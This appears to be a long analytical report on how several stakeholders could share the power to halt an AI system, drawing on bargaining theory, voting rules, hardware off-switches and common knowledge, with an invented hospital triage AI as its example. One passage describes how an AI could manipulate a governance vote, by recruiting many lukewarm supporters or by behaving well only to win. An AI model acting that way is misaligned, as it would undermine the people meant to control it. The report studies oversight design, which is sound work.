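| Holders | Chance that running is worthwhile | Chance that all agree to pay 0.4 |
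|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% |

A cleverer scheme could charge enthusiastic holders more, but they would then have a reason to hide their enthusiasm. Only the risk of changing the decision deters a holder from lying, and that risk shrinks as more holders join.

*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) extends the result to parties whose information is partly correlated, provided the procedure treats everyone alike. In a large enough group, bargaining either leaves the status quo almost unchanged or forces a loss on somebody. The paper cites American oil fields, where owners widely agreed that it would be efficient to operate each field as a single unit. As late as 1975, more than a century after the first discovery, about 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not completely unified.

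These theorems concern large groups, so they have little bearing on three holders such as the hospital, its developer and one regulator. They are a much stronger reason not to give dozens of stakeholders a veto each. In principle, it can help if the holders' information is correlated, as it may be if the developer and the hospital have seen the same errors. Under earlier theorems that Lehrer and Neeman discuss, a designer can use even slight correlation to carry out almost any rule. But the designer must know how each party's beliefs about the others depend on its own interests, and few contract drafters could know that.

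### Reversing the default

In all these theorems, a party that can refuse a change can keep the default in place. In the earlier case, the triage AI costs the hospital 30 a month and earns the developer 10, and the hospital has to pay the developer to consent to a halt. If the AI is instead off until both authorise it, the hospital can refuse, and the developer would have to offer at least 30 to get it started. That is more than the developer earns, so the AI stays off without any payment.

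Reversing the default doesn't remove the bargaining problem. If the AI instead brings the hospital 30 and costs the developer 10, then under the off-by-default rule the hospital must pay the developer to agree to a useful system.

| Default and rule | Who can refuse | Result if bargaining fails |
|---|---|---|
| Running; all must agree to halt | Any holder that gains from running | A harmful system stays on |
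| Off; all must authorise | Any holder that loses from running | A useful system stays off |
| Running; any one can halt | Any holder that loses from running | A useful system goes off |

The default should therefore depend on which failure is worse. An off-by-default rule suits an AI with a safe substitute. If there is no such substitute, a single holder's refusal could cause an emergency.

A quorum, under which no single holder can refuse, sometimes makes a holder accept a loss.

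### When the holders know one another's interests

The holders may know one another's interests well after years of working together, while an outsider such as a court does not. A designer can then use each holder's knowledge to check the others. The goal is a procedure in which every Nash equilibrium leads to an outcome that satisfies the chosen rule.

Maskin's theorem, published in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999), gives two conditions that together make this possible for three or more parties. *Monotonicity* requires a rule that approves an outcome to keep approving it when the parties' rankings change, as long as the outcome does not fall relative to any alternative in anyone's ranking. *No veto power* requires the rule to approve any outcome that all parties, or all but one, rank first.

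*Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) describes the procedure behind the proof. Every party reports what everyone wants. If the reports match, the outcome that the rule prescribes goes ahead. A lone dissenter can get a different outcome only if, according to the others' reports, the dissenter would gain nothing from it. If two or more parties dissent, a game in which the parties name numbers decides whose wish prevails. Such disagreement can last in equilibrium only if all the parties, or all but one, already have their favourite outcome. In that case, the no-veto condition ensures that the rule approves that outcome.

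Suppose the developer and the hospital want the triage AI to run, but the regulator wants it halted. If any one holder can halt the AI, the regulator can override the other two, which violates Maskin's no-veto-power condition. A rule requiring unanimity to halt also violates the condition when two holders want a halt and the third refuses. With n holders, any halt quorum from 2 to n − 1 satisfies it. Maskin's guarantee therefore covers a quorum of two out of three, but neither of the rules that give each holder a veto.

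A rule that fails "no veto power" can still be possible to carry out. Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, found the exact requirement for three or more parties, which is weaker. One of Maskin and Sjostrom's examples fits a system with graded shutdown. Three parties choose between two options by majority, and a third option is acceptable only if all of them rank it first. This rule violates "no veto power", but a suitable procedure can carry it out. For the triage AI, a majority could decide between running and pausing, and retirement could require everyone to rank it first.

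The unanimous-halt rule also passes the weaker test if no holder is indifferent. The resulting procedure removes the equilibrium in which all three holders want a halt but stay silent. To keep the AI running, the holders have to name one who objects to a halt, and that holder alone can still call for one. If they name the developer when it wants the AI stopped, the developer gains by calling for the halt, so the false report cannot be an equilibrium.

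With only two parties, "no veto power" would require the rule to approve each party's favourite, even when the two disagree. Moore and Repullo give a separate condition for this case, which they regard as the most important one for contracts and bargaining. There are other ways around a veto:

- Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, let the parties move in up to three stages. If there is a private good such as money, almost any rule becomes possible, often even with two parties.
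- Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, show that at least three parties can do without the condition if the procedure may use lotteries or awards, neither of which occurs in equilibrium.

Maskin and Sjostrom warn that some of the most general procedures get people to report truthfully by threatening very bad outcomes, such as destroying something useful. The threat fails if the parties can renegotiate. A contract could require the triage AI to be permanently retired if reports conflict, but a developer and a hospital that both want a sound system back would sign a new contract. Maskin's result also assumes that the true situation is common knowledge among the holders, which is doubtful if each sees different error reports.

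### A model with two markets for one AI

Chandra and colleagues propose that the people an AI affects decide, period by period, whether it may run and how much computing power it gets. Each person has a budget of "governance currency", separate from computing power. Those who benefit from the AI contribute to an authorisation market, and those it harms contribute to a halt market. The AI has no budget and cannot contribute.

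The weight of each side is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₘ)².

If five supporters give 4 each, their side scores (5 × √4)² = 100. A single objector who gives 36 scores (√36)² = 36. The supporters win, although they gave only 20 in total.

The AI starts only if the supporters' lead reaches a starting threshold, but once running, it continues as long as the lead stays above a lower halting threshold. This keeps small changes in opinion from switching it on and off. The following results for different numbers of supporters assume the same objector and invented thresholds of 50 for starting and 20 for halting.

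| Supporters giving 4 each | Lead over the objector | If the AI is off | If the AI is running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 − 36 = 64 | Starts | Continues |
| 4 | 64 − 36 = 28 | Stays off | Continues |
| 3 | 36 − 36 = 0 | Stays off | Halts |

The supporters must also reach a minimum weight of their own. A larger lead gives the AI more computing power, but only up to a safety ceiling that outside evaluators certify. No amount of support can raise this ceiling. If the evaluators withdraw their approval, the AI stops regardless of the vote.

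A signed licence carries the decision to the chips, which stop when the licence expires or the budget runs out. The chips are therefore off by default, as in the proposals that Perez describes. Whoever keeps the signing key also becomes a very powerful holder. Chandra and colleagues suggest splitting the key among stakeholders' representatives, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent.

If the AI stays off, contributors get their money back, with a bonus for contributing early. If it runs, the money is spent. The deployer also posts a bond, which it forfeits to harmed objectors if an investigation confirms the harm. In exchange, a deployer that stays within the authorised limits faces no liability beyond the bond. Chandra and colleagues expect few companies to adopt the scheme voluntarily without such an incentive. They have in mind regulators that require it, cooperatives whose members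 want it, and laboratories that use a reduced version internally.

#### What the proofs establish

The first result concerns whether people are honest about which side they are on. For any given amount, someone whom the AI harms never gains by supporting it. A beneficiary supports it only if the contribution and the early bonus together are no more than the run is worth to them. Someone who values the run at 10, contributes 8 and would get a bonus of 3 if the AI stayed off prefers it to stay off, since 10 − 8 is less than 3. The result does not show that people reveal how much they gain or lose, as they do under pivotal payments.

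A second result shows that contributing early is at least as good as waiting if nobody else reacts to the timing. The main theorem describes the equilibria that no group of objectors could overturn. In these, the AI starts exactly when the square-root weights, calculated from what people would be willing to give, pass the thresholds. But the theorem assumes that everyone's gains and losses are common knowledge, so it leaves out the private information that makes the problem hard. It also assumes, following earlier work on crowdfunding, that people are willing to contribute up to their full value minus the bonus.

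The proof also assumes that outvoted objectors lose nothing by contributing, because they get a refund. But the model's payoff formula deducts everyone's contribution whenever the AI runs. Under that formula, an objector who expects to be outvoted does better to give nothing, unless the chance of compensation makes up for the contribution. The equilibrium in the theorem may therefore not exist.

#### Where the model does not apply

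Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from the market and leave them to the safety ceiling. They consider the scheme suitable for an AI with a definite community of stakeholders, reversible effects, verifiable outcomes, and an impact that grows with the computing power it uses. An AI that allocates electricity on a local grid is a strong candidate, but the triage AI is a weak one because a patient may die after a single wrong ranking that took almost no computing power.

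Hardware can confirm which model ran and how much computation it used, but not whether the model hurt anyone. Determining harm takes an audit or something like a court, and people must be able to challenge the finding. Chandra and colleagues also want a halt to be a pause with a review instead of an instant kill switch, and they accept that some effects will occur before the halt begins.

Chandra and colleagues think the deepest problem is that the AI may manipulate its own voters. It could persuade stakeholders, create the appearance of popular support, or behave well only to win the next vote. The square-root formula makes some of this easier. If the AI wins over a sixth supporter who gives 4, its side's total rises from 100 to 144. If the sixth supporter is lukewarm and gives only 0.04 instead, the total still rises by about 4, a hundred times the contribution. The AI therefore gains most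 by recruiting many people who barely care. Chandra and colleagues define resistance to manipulation but leave open how to achieve it.

False identities have a similar effect. If the lone objector could pose as four people giving 9 each, the halt side would count 144 instead of 36 and would win. The model assumes that another system has already verified that each contributor is a different person.

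### Whether a majority should outvote an intense objector

Chandra and colleagues present it as a strength of the design that five supporters can outvote one objector, because broad support prevails over wealth. But if contributions match what people gain and lose, the five supporters gain 20 in total from the run and the objector loses 36. An AI that maximised the sum of their payoffs would value the run at −16 and would do better to switch itself off than to wait for this vote.

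The formula also treats the same total harm differently depending on how many people share it. Three objectors who give 12 each contribute 36 in total, but their contributions count as 108, which is enough to defeat the supporters. If the same harm fell entirely on one person, it would count for a third as much.

Discounting a large contribution makes sense if it comes from wealth, because a rival company could otherwise buy a halt to a useful system. Equal, non-transferable budgets would prevent this more directly, but the model allows budgets to differ. If budgets were equal, a large contribution would show that a person cares more about this decision than about others, and the square root would discount that information.

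Requiring broad support for a halt also guards against one holder's false alarm, but a lone objector may know something the others don't, or bear nearly all of the harm. A nurse may see that the triage AI keeps ranking children too low, while the administrators see only shorter queues. A design that lets them outvote her is then faulty. The bond doesn't fully fix this, because it compensates only harmed people who contributed to the halt market, and only after the harm.

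No one can tell from the contributions alone whether an objector is rich, mistaken or about to be hurt. Here too, letting any one person call a short pause would give time to find out, and whether the AI ran in the longer term could still depend on broad support. The model's review comes too late for this, because it begins only once the objectors have enough weight to halt the AI.

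## Voting rules for halting an AI system

In a vote, each holder states a preference, and a rule turns the stated preferences into a decision without payments. *Social choice theory* is the study of such rules. Most of its theorems are about elections and committees, so applying them to the triage AI is an extrapolation. The holders' preferences used here are invented.

### Two options

Suppose the holders can only run the triage AI or halt it, and it halts if at least k of them press the halt button. For a holder who wants a halt, pressing changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 others press, in which case she gets the halt. Pressing is therefore never worse for her than not pressing, and sometimes better. By the same reasoning, a holder who wants the AI to run should never press.

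This holds for every k from 1 to n, including the rules where any one holder can halt the system (k = 1) and where all holders must agree to halt it (k = n). A group of holders can't all gain by lying together either, because changing the result always requires someone who preferred the original result to report falsely.

The argument depends on each holder caring only about the result and knowing which result is in its interest. It fails for the holders described earlier who lose something by pressing or are unsure whether the AI is faulty. Silence from everyone also remains an equilibrium under the unanimous-halt rule, although a holder who wants a halt can never do better by staying silent than by pressing.

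Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. Treating both options alike is not obviously desirable for an off switch, because a mistaken halt and a failure to halt when needed seldom do equal harm.

### Three or more options

Honest voting is harder to secure when the holders can vote to restrict the AI as well as to halt it or let it run, because they then have three options. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one option from the voters' rankings without using chance. If such a rule can pick any of at least three options, and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always decides the result or some voter can sometimes gain by reporting a false ranking.

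Suppose the three holders rank the options as follows.

| Holder | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Run | Restrict | Shut down |
| Hospital | Restrict | Run | Shut down |
| Regulator | Shut down | Restrict | Run |

Their contract requires them to choose by majority which measure to propose, restriction or shutdown, and then vote on whether to adopt it. If all three vote honestly, restriction beats shutdown by two votes to one, and the hospital and the regulator then adopt it. The developer can get a result it prefers by voting with the regulator to propose shutdown. The hospital and the developer then reject shutdown, and the AI keeps running without restrictions. The regulator can prevent this by voting to propose restriction, but then it too must vote against its true preference.

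The theorem does not apply if the holders' preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that, with the options ordered from mild to severe, each holder likes an option less the further it lies from that holder's favourite. Under one possible rule, each holder names one degree of intervention. The AI is shut down if at least two holders name shutdown, and otherwise restricted if at least one names restriction or something more severe. In the example, the result is restriction. The developer can't improve on it, because naming shutdown would cause a shutdown. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that holders can't gain by misstating their preferences under rules of this type, so different quorums for different degrees of intervention need not invite manipulation.

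The pattern can easily fail. Restricting the AI may require the developer to maintain a second version of its software, and the developer would then rather run the full system or shut it down. If the developer honestly names "run", the result is restriction, its worst outcome. If the developer names "shutdown" instead, the AI is shut down, which the developer prefers to restriction.

### What a veto does to stability

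A decision may also fail to last. Suppose any two of the three holders can change the AI's status at any time, and their rankings are now:

- developer: run, restrict, shut down;
- hospital: restrict, shut down, run;
- regulator: shut down, run, restrict.

If the AI is running, the hospital and the regulator shut it down. The developer and the hospital then restart it in restricted form, and the developer and the regulator then lift the restriction. Every option loses to another, so the three parties could repeat this cycle indefinitely.

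A *winning coalition* is a group large enough to make a change. An option is in the *core* if no winning coalition unanimously prefers another option. In this example, the core is empty.

Kenjiro Nakamura showed in 1979 that, with finitely many options, the core contains at least one option whatever the voters' rankings exactly when there are fewer options than the rule's *Nakamura number*. This is the smallest number of winning coalitions with no member common to all of them. If q of n holders must agree to any change, and q is a majority but less than n, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up.

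A voting rule is guaranteed to avoid cycles, where successive votes lead from one option to another and back again, only if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. When two of three holders must agree, this number is 3, so only a choice between two options is safe from cycles. Requiring three of five holders also gives 3. Requiring four of five gives 5, which is enough for four options: run, restrict, pause and shut down. If any single holder could both halt and restart the AI, the number would be 2, and even a choice between running and halting could go back and forth.

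If every winning coalition includes the same holder, the core is never empty, because no coalition can replace that holder's favourite option without its consent. A veto therefore guarantees a stable outcome, but that outcome may be the one the veto holder prefers. The definition also assumes that the same coalitions can make every change. Off switches often don't fit this assumption, since a party that can stop a system alone may need everyone's consent to restart it.

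Tsebelis's theory of veto players explains why adding vetoes can make change harder. Suppose the AI currently sorts all patients, and each holder accepts a change only if it brings the share of patients sorted closer to that holder's ideal. The regulator's ideal is 20%, the hospital's 60% and the developer's 90%. If only the regulator has a veto, any reduction is possible. If the hospital also has one, the share can't fall below 20%, because anything lower is further from the hospital's ideal than 100% is. Adding the developer's veto raises the minimum to 80%. A fourth holder with an ideal of 70% would make no difference, because it would accept every change the other three accept. Resistance to change therefore depends on how far apart the holders' ideals are as well as on the number of holders.

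### A veto in proportion to size

Giving each holder a veto over everything is not the only way to protect a minority. In 1981 Moulin proposed the *proportional veto*, under which a group can block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. With m options and n voters, a group of s can block

⌈ms/n⌉ − 1 options,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With four options and three holders, one holder can block one option and two holders together can block two.

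Suppose the developer and the hospital both rank the options run, restrict, pause, shut down, and the regulator ranks them in reverse. A majority vote would leave the AI running, while a right to shut it down alone would let the regulator end the service. Under the proportional veto, the regulator blocks running and the other two block pausing and shutting down, which leaves restriction. The majority gets the best option the regulator hasn't blocked, and the regulator avoids its worst outcome. Moulin proved that the proportional veto always leaves at least one option.

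Under this rule, a single holder can block an option only if there are more options than holders. If the three holders can only choose between running and halting the AI, the rule is the same as a majority vote.

The result also depends on who writes the list of options. The developer could add a fifth option, "run with a warning label", which it and the hospital rank just below running. One holder can still block only one option, but two together can now block three. The regulator blocks running, the developer and the hospital block the three options that don't involve running, and the AI runs with a label. Holders who adopt a proportional veto would have to fix the list in advance or let a neutral party remove near-duplicates.

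### When the AI must favour whoever predicted better

Holders of shutdown or veto rights can't vote on every decision an AI makes, so the AI needs a way to weigh its principals' interests. If the principals agree on the facts, it can maximise a weighted sum of their payoffs with fixed weights. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) proved that fixed weights can fail to produce a *Pareto-optimal* plan when the principals have different beliefs. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no change would make one principal better off, by her own forecast, without making another worse off, by his. The theorem covers AI with several principals, whether or not they can shut it down.

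In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. They both prefer this plan although neither cares about the colour. A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's preferences can't match this plan, since it would favour the same person, or split the cake, whatever the colour.

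The theorem generalises the bet. At each step, the AI must choose the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁ · E₁ + w₂ · P₂ · E₂.

Here w is a principal's starting weight, P is the probability that this principal's beliefs assigned to what the AI has since observed, and E is the principal's expected payoff from the action under those beliefs. The AI therefore gives more weight to the interests of principals who better predicted its observations.

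Suppose the developer and the hospital start with equal weights. The developer thinks each month has an 80% chance of passing without a serious error, and the hospital thinks the chance is 40%. After three months without a serious error, the ratio of their weights is 0.8³ to 0.4³, or 8 to 1. The hospital agreed to this arrangement because it expected its weight to increase, but the AI now gives the hospital's interests one-ninth of the total weight.

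#### Why the loser may reach for the switch

Critch and Russell add that the bargain works only if the principals still honour it after their bets are settled. They leave the case in which principals keep some control over the AI to later work. To extend the cake example, suppose either owner can switch the robot off after it announces its decision, and stopping it gives each owner 5. If the cake is red, Bob would get nothing, so he stops the robot. Alice does the same if it is green. Knowing this, the owners do best to have the robot always split the cake, so each expects 20 instead of the 27 each would expect without the switch.

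Under the unanimous-halt rule, the winner would refuse to stop the robot and the bet would stand. The any-one-can-halt rule limits how far an AI can shift its weights, because the loser can stop it once they prefer a halt. The hospital would reach that point when an AI with other priorities was worth less to it than no AI.

The lost gain was partly illusory. The bet produces 30 in total whatever the colour, while the even split produces 40. The bet looks better only because Alice and Bob each expect to win, and they can't both be right about the odds. The figure of 27 therefore makes the argument against letting one holder halt the AI look stronger than it is. The argument would be stronger if the parties refused to share an AI without such a bet, because Critch and Russell mainly worry that states which can't agree on a joint system will race to build separate ones.

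Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, also notes that a Pareto-optimal plan may give a party less than it could get without any agreement, or even ignore that party altogether. Critch warns too that parties may exaggerate how well they would do alone to bargain for more weight. A holder could exaggerate its readiness to halt the AI for the same reason.

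The theorem also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and have already learned what they can from the disagreement. If a hospital knows that the developer has seen error reports from other sites, it should ask for those reports before betting against the developer. Critch suggests that a party might trade some of its weight for such information.

### Switches shared by states

Several proposals would build a shared switch into the chips that run AI. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential function. Every circuit starts with an allowance of zero. To add to it, the circuit generates a random number, an authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit stops working when none is left.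 Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100 chip.

The chips are off by default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Petrie leaves open who should authorise them, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement. Requiring several parties to sign together would protect against the theft of a key.

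Requiring more parties to sign to keep the chips running makes them harder to misuse but easier for one state to shut down. If three of five parties must sign, a thief needs three keys, and three refusals stop the chips. If all five must sign, a thief needs five keys, but one refusal stops the chips.

#### Who may block a change of rules

Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* covers rules that chips with these guarantees would enforce, such as a ban on training very large models without safety checks. All approvers would have to sign a new rule, while a majority could extend an old one. Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity for new rules because it prevents a group of states from writing rules against a rival, such as one that slows down the type of chip the rival mainly uses. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block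 a change alone. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four to block it.

Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules are. If extensions needed every signature too, a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

If one signature were enough to extend a rule, a state could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. If a majority of three approvers had to sign, two could still withhold their signatures to extract concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove which rules they are running, and that the devices holding the signing keys could number each signature so that a state could not approve two conflicting versions.

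They also consider accepting that any one approver can stop the whole industry. They argue that AI development could affect everyone's survival, so it should go ahead only if all major stakeholders consent. Such a veto would be easier to accept if it covered chips used for research but not those running hospitals and other critical services.

Chips whose rules had expired could revert to a *baseline ruleset* instead of locking. The baseline would always permit small computations, and might permit most uses other than research. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline, which would make a k-of-n rule more acceptable, and threatening to withhold a signature would be less effective. But a baseline would be very hard to build into early chips, and major states would probably still refuse to be shut out of advanced research indefinitely.

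#### Whether states would keep to the agreement

Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers, each of which gets 1 from keeping to the agreement. If one defects, both race. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that racing ends in catastrophe and p the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. Neither side gains by defecting if

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

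With W = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement is stable if p is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3, the limit would fall to about 68%.

Rules enforced by the chips could make p higher than simple inspections would. But a state that got around those rules would be unrestricted while its rivals' chips still restricted them. Under an agreement based on inspections, the rivals could respond at once.

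#### Deterrence without a shared button

States may also be able to stop one another's AI without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, predicts that states will disable rival AI projects that threaten their survival, and calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In effect, this gives every state capable of sabotage the power to halt a rival's project alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that such deterrence would slow both sides down but could lead to military escalation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the deterrence would be stable only if states could see and sabotage each other's projects and terrorists could not steal from them.

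Aarne and Petrie describe a gentler version in which each bloc can withhold licences from the other's chips. They expect blocs to use this power rarely, and mainly to pressure the leading bloc to slow down or share its technology.

The proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence combines a quorum with the threat of force. An international organisation would concentrate most advanced computing in a few monitored facilities, and roughly 30% of member states, acting together, could switch off any of it. With 30 members, nine could order a halt, so preventing one would take 22 refusals. The low quorum is meant to stop a coalition from shielding a dangerous project, while still requiring more than a few states to agree. As a last resort, a single state could attack the facilities, which would be far from population centres.

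That last resort undermines the quorum, because a state with missiles doesn't need eight allies to act. The vote constrains only states that are too weak to act alone or that fear retaliation. The vote may still be useful if it gives a worried state a quicker and safer option than an attack.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that development of superintelligence stay halted by default until it can proceed safely. The agreement would take effect in stages as governments located existing AI chips and began to monitor them.

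### Safeguard or deadlock

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for vetoes in research that could have military uses. They say responsibility is spread over researchers, universities, funders and buyers, so nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a harmful use. They add that an institution that holds back on its own loses money to less careful competitors. They propose a legally protected veto over transfer and deployment, but not over inquiry or publication. Specific risks would trigger it, a committee that includes affected communities would decide, and the losing side could appeal.

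Sahoo and colleagues' toy model supports this less than it seems to, because it assumes that a veto makes 100% of responsibility enforceable. Without a veto, the model puts the enforceable share among n actors at αⁿ⁻¹/n, where α is the chance that each actor coordinates. With six actors and α = 0.95, that is 13%. Sahoo and colleagues also expect institutional inertia, warn that hostile actors could capture the veto, and call for studies of real veto decisions.

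Critch and Krueger draw an analogy with hiring committees, which usually reject a candidate whom one member strongly opposes, because that member may have noticed a problem that others in the company would run into later. But a company can interview someone else, while a hospital that has dismissed its triage nurses may have nothing to replace the AI if it is halted.

Deadlock is a stronger objection to some vetoes than to others because it leaves the default in place. If Sahoo and colleagues' committee can't agree to lift a veto, the military goes without a new system, whereas if Aarne and Petrie's approvers can't agree on a stricter rule, the old one can stay in force even after advances in AI have made it inadequate. A veto over starting something dangerous is therefore a better safeguard than a veto over tightening the rules for something already running. Expiry dates narrow the difference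 because enough refusals to extend a lax rule will make it lapse, but the same number of refusals can also stop a system that people need.

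## What the parties must know about one another

Under a quorum of two out of three, a hospital that wants to stop the triage AI needs a second holder to press its switch too. The hospital needs to know who the other holders are, whether their switches work and what would persuade them. Game theorists usually assume that the game is common knowledge, which avoids such questions. Some have studied what happens without that assumption, but in markets and messaging rather than in AI systems with several holders. Applying their work to the triage AI is an extrapolation, and the numbers in the triage examples are invented.

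### A formal account of common knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of the concept, in his 1969 book *Convention*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Lewis explained how people can meet this condition. They need a public event that shows everyone both the fact and that the others have noticed it, such as an announcement on a call that all three holders have joined.

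*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. Suppose an alarm about the triage AI has four possible causes, of which 1, 2 and 3 are dangerous and 4 is harmless. The developer's logs show only whether the cause is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. The hospital's records show only whether the cause is 4. The actual cause is 1.

Both holders know that the AI is dangerous, since the developer has narrowed the cause to 1 or 2 and the hospital to 1, 2 or 3. But the hospital can't rule out cause 3, and if the cause were 3, the developer couldn't rule out cause 4. The hospital therefore doesn't know whether the developer knows that the AI is dangerous.

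Aumann's definition follows such chains to their end. It builds a list that starts with the true state and every state that one party can't rule out. It then adds every state that the other party couldn't rule out in any of those, and so on until no new states appear. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state on the list. Here the chain runs from cause 1 to 2, 3 and 4, so the danger is not common knowledge. The definition assumes that each party knows which states the other can tell apart, so the hospital must know, for example, how detailed the developer's logs are.

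Aumann also proved that if two people start with the same beliefs, and their current estimates of a probability are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal, so the two can't "agree to disagree". Suppose the developer puts the chance of a fault at 5% and the hospital at 40%, and both keep to these figures after hearing each other out. Then they must have started from different beliefs, or at least one of them has made a mistake or suspects the other of making one. Even if they agreed on the chance, they could disagree about whether to halt the AI, because they may weigh the consequences differently.

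### What the shutdown models take for granted

A game can be common knowledge even when one player knows something the others don't. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* uses a standard device in which chance picks one of several possible games. The AI doesn't know which one chance picked, but both players know the possibilities and their probabilities. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* makes a similar assumption.

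Agrawal and colleagues assume that the AIs' beliefs are common knowledge among the AIs, and their advertising example depends on this assumption. If the first AI waited for the manager, the second would expect 0.40 from waiting and 0.39 from launching, so it would wait too. The second AI launches only because it knows the first AI's beliefs and can work out that the first will launch.

For an AI with several holders, assuming that the game is common knowledge combines six separate claims. The parties know:

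1. who holds a switch;
2. that each switch works;
3. what each holder gains or loses from a halt;
4. what would make each holder press;
5. whether someone has already pressed;
6. what the AI knows about all of this.

The parts of this list that must be known differ from rule to rule. The table shows what the holders must know for a halt to happen if pressing the button has a downside for them, and what an AI must know to decide whether to wait for them.

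| Claim | Any one can halt | Quorum, k of n | Unanimous halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who holds a switch | One willing holder knows that it has one | Each of k willing holders knows of enough others | Every holder knows of all the others |
| 2. Switches work | That holder's own | At least k | All n |
| 3. Gains and losses | That holder's own | Its own, and that enough others gain | Its own, and that all the others gain |
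| 4. What makes each press | Not needed for a halt, but affects who leaves it to others | Needed for at least k − 1 others | Needed for all the others |
| 5. Earlier presses | Needed before a restart | Shows how many are missing | Shows who is missing |
| 6. What the AI knows | That one press is enough | Which presses count, and the value of k | That one refusal keeps it running |

Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer to the human without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. They found no simple pattern between these extremes, and constructed a case in which giving the AI less information makes it defer less often. Hiding the holders' arrangements from the AI is therefore not a reliable way to make it defer.

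### Two holders and an unreliable channel

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that many rounds of confirmation can be a poor substitute for common knowledge. Suppose the developer and the hospital must both press to halt the triage AI. Each gains X = 3 if a faulty AI is halted, and loses c = 2 by pressing, whether or not the halt happens. If the AI is faulty and both press, each gains 1 overall, but a holder who presses alone loses 2.

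Only the developer can see whether the AI is faulty. The chance of a fault is 49%, the figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. If there is a fault, the developer's computer automatically emails the hospital's, and each computer confirms every message it receives. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and a lost message ends the exchange. The computers send 100 messages on average. Each holder then sees how many messages its own computer sent and decides whether to press.

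- A developer that sees no fault doesn't press.
- A hospital that has received nothing is 99% sure that the AI is sound, so it doesn't press.
- Suppose the developer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message got lost (1%) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 1% = 0.99%). The chance that the hospital received nothing is therefore just over half. Pressing is worth at most 0.497 × 3 − 2 ≈ −0.51, so the developer doesn't press.
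- A hospital that has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more faces the same odds about the developer, so it doesn't press either.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Neither holder presses, even if both know of the fault and each knows that the other knows. If the fault were common knowledge, pressing together would be an equilibrium.

The result depends on the stakes. A holder waiting for a confirmation thinks there is slightly less than an even chance that the other will press, so pressing is worth less than X/2 − c. Pressing therefore has a negative expected value whenever X is at most 2c. If a halt were worth 5 instead of 3, the developer could reasonably press after one unconfirmed message, since 0.497 × 5 − 2 ≈ 0.49.

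Removing the confirmations also helps. If the developer sends one message that nobody confirms, it can be 99% sure that the hospital has received it. If the hospital presses on receiving the message, pressing is worth 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 to the developer. A hospital that receives the message knows that the developer has found a fault. Both holders pressing is then an equilibrium, but so is neither pressing.

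*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* describes a mediator who achieves something similar by informing both players in the same way, which lets them coordinate if messages rarely fail. If a monitoring service emailed both holders separately, pressing would be worthwhile as long as each message failed no more than a third of the time, because (1 − 1/3) × 3 = 2.

More meetings may not help if none of them includes every party. *Faulty Communication* finds that the problem persists when message timing is more realistic, and also when more than two players meet in public but never all together. A call between the developer and the hospital, then one between the hospital and the regulator, could therefore fail where a single call with all three would succeed.

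Real holders may not reason through so many steps, which experiments could test. But a similar loss occurs even without messages.

### Why a joint halt must be worth twice its cost

van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied games in which each player sees a slightly inaccurate version of the payoffs. They called these *global games*. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, applied the idea to projects that succeed only if enough people contribute, and a joint halt is a project of this kind.

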